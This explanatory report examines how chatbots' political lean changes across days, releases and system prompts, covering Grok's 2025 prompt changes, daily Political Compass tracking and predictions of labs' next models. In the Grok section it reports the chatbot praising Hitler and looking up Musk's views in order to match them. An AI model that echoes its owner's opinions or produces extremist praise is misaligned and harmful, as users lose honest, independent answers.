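Vasilyev's experiment measured the chatbots' judgments rather than their wording. It ran twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, using the chatbots' ordinary consumer apps. The table gives the typical difference between two scores for the same presidential action. It excludes Mistral's chatbot, which changed midway through the experiment.

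| Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27–0.39 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 |
| Different models, same day | 0.67–0.88 |

Switching to a different model therefore changed a judgment more than waiting most of a month did. Much of the increase between the first two rows appeared overnight, so it was not drift. The order of the questions changed each day but was the same for both runs on a given day. As the gap between runs grew from 1 day to 25, the difference rose by only 0.06 to 0.14 points.

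The larger changes happened abruptly. Mistral's chatbot changed in the middle of the month along with its interface, and its scores 25 days apart differed by about 1 point. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later knowledge cutoff date, and its judgments shifted on exactly those days before returning to normal. Claude Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The apps showed little or no sign of these changes. An auditor who tested Sonnet 5 only once had a one-in-five chance of testing it on an unusual day.

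Over a longer period, the labs' models may be moving together. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Vasilyev, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on political questions every week for 36 weeks. All three drifted slightly to the right, often when a new release came out, and hedged more. If they moved by similar amounts, the gaps between the labs stayed about the same, but comparing one lab's models from the start of the period with another's from the end would have made the shared drift look like a difference between the labs.

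### Grok's changing instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok shows how quickly a lab can alter a lean. In 2025 Grok told a user on X, Musk's social network, that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

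xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the unauthorised change of May 2025, Neowin reported, so the dates of many later changes are known.

| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| May 14 | An employee adds instructions about "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI soon removes |
| About July 6 | xAI tells Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims |
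| Soon after July 6 | xAI withdraws the July instructions after Grok praises Hitler |
| July 9 | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 |
| July 11 | xAI tells Grok to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly |
| July 15 | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers |

Fortune (2025) reported on July 8 that users saw Grok shift to the right. PolitiFact describes the wording of Grok's new instructions. According to The Decoder, xAI blamed the extremist answers on an outdated instruction that made Grok imitate the tone of posts on X.

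The New York Times measured the effect of these changes, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The newspaper's reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC, using system prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but with the July prompt it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

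Replaying old prompts on one unchanged model is a clever way to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. It may not reproduce exactly what users saw in May, though, because xAI also changed the model in July.

The Times, quoted in FlowingData (2025), reported that by July 11 more than half of Grok's 41 answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. So around 35 answers had changed, but a single lean score would have missed most of those changes. If all the shifts were the same size, they would mostly cancel, and the average would move only as much as if about seven answers had shifted right and none left.

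xAI also sold a version to businesses without these instructions, and it answered the same questions much more neutrally. The rightward shift was therefore mostly a property of the public chatbot and not of the underlying model. Nor did it last. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* says that later changes brought Grok back towards neutrality, and American raters judged one of xAI's models from that summer to be the most left-wing they saw, as *AI’s Political Architecture* reports.

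Grok 4's lean could also have drifted without any new release or prompt. When users asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that, so its answer to a political question could change whenever Musk posted something new about it. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes xAI's admission of this flaw and notes that the company then added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" (Willison).

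### A questionnaire every day

The website Tracking AI, founded by the journalist Maxim Lott, has been collecting a much simpler record since the early days of chatbots. It gives the major chatbots the Political Compass Test every day. Because the statements stay the same, a change in a model's score cannot come from a change in the questions.

The site's treatment of refusals is a weakness. If a model refuses a question ten times, the site marks the refusal but scores the model's most recent earlier answer. A model that began to refuse every political question would therefore keep the same score indefinitely. Its lean would look unusually stable, and the change in its behaviour would appear only in the refusal marks.

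Lott wrote in 2023 that every major chatbot was left-wing on economics and relatively libertarian on social issues, with Google's Bard among the furthest left and Claude among the most moderate. In Sakhawat and colleagues' later audit of six labs, Google was the furthest left on the test's economic scale and Anthropic was second. This suggests that a lab's position relative to its competitors can change while it stays on the same side of the scale, but the comparison is loose because Lott was describing both axes and the later test included only one Anthropic model.

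In two studies, OpenAI's newer models remained left-wing and libertarian but moved to the right. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) reports Political Compass scores of −6.59 on economics and −6.07 on social issues for GPT-3.5, and −5.40 and −4.73 for GPT-4. *“Turning right”?*, a larger study, ran the test over 3,000 times on several versions of ChatGPT and found the same pattern, with a significant shift to the right. According to ZME Science, two of the versions it compared were both called GPT-3.5 Turbo, one from June 2023 and one from that November. A product name alone therefore doesn't identify a release. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues propose repeating audits across versions because labs often update their models without telling users.

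### Predicting the next release

A lab effect is useful only if it predicts how the lab's next release will compare with competitors' models. Predicting that OpenAI's next model will score left of centre on the Political Compass doesn't show a lab effect, because the same prediction would be right for almost any lab.

Bosnjakovic's data contain some evidence that labs keep their lean over time. Across four changes of major version, the newer generation had lower failure scores in 26 of 30 comparisons, yet the order of the labs persisted. The reported p-value of 0.00003 was calculated as if the 30 comparisons were independent. If only the four version changes are independent, improvement in all four would happen by chance one time in sixteen. The improvement also affects comparisons between labs, because a lab with newer models in the sample would look better for that reason alone.

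An improvement in avoiding failures is weak evidence about lean, because all labs want fewer failures but don't all want to move their models in the same direction on taxation. A model's sensitivity to how it is tested can also change between generations. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 at the same size, 27 billion parameters. The newer model reacted more strongly to being told the user's ideology, but both reacted about equally to politically loaded terms in multiple-choice questions.

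The rough variance shares indicate how well a lab's past releases could predict its next one if the lab's tendency stayed constant. Three past releases can predict a share of the variation in next releases equal to the variance share multiplied by the partial-pooling weight. The table also gives the chance that two labs' next releases will rank in the same order as the labs' past averages. The calculations assume normal distributions and enough questions to make each release's score practically exact.

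| Variance share | Predictable variation in next releases | Chance that two labs keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 14% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 83% |

At the low end of this range, two labs' records predict which lab's next model will be further left only slightly better than a coin toss, while at the high end they predict it well. But most of Bosnjakovic's scales do not measure political lean, so the true share for lean could lie outside the range.

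The prediction also depends on whether the lab's tendency changes between releases. In the worked example, lab A's three releases averaged −5, and a model with a constant lab effect predicts −3.75 for the next release, regardless of the order of the three scores. An alternative model assumes that the lab's tendency typically moves by 4 points between releases.

| Three past releases, in order | Prediction with a constant tendency | Prediction with a drifting tendency |
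|---|---|---|
| −9, −5, −1 | −3.75 | −2.5 |
| −1, −5, −9 | −3.75 | −6.8 |

Three releases are too few to show which assumption is right. If a lab announces new guidelines on political answers, or changes its system prompt as xAI did, its older releases should get less weight. Similarly, Reid Research's telephone polls became a poorer guide to its house effect in 2017.

Bosnjakovic recommends treating a lab's signature as a starting assumption and testing the specific model configuration that an organisation plans to use. The worked example supports this advice. Even with a constant tendency, the prediction for lab A's next release had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, while asking the model 1,000 questions after release would measure its average on that test with a standard error of about 1.3 points.
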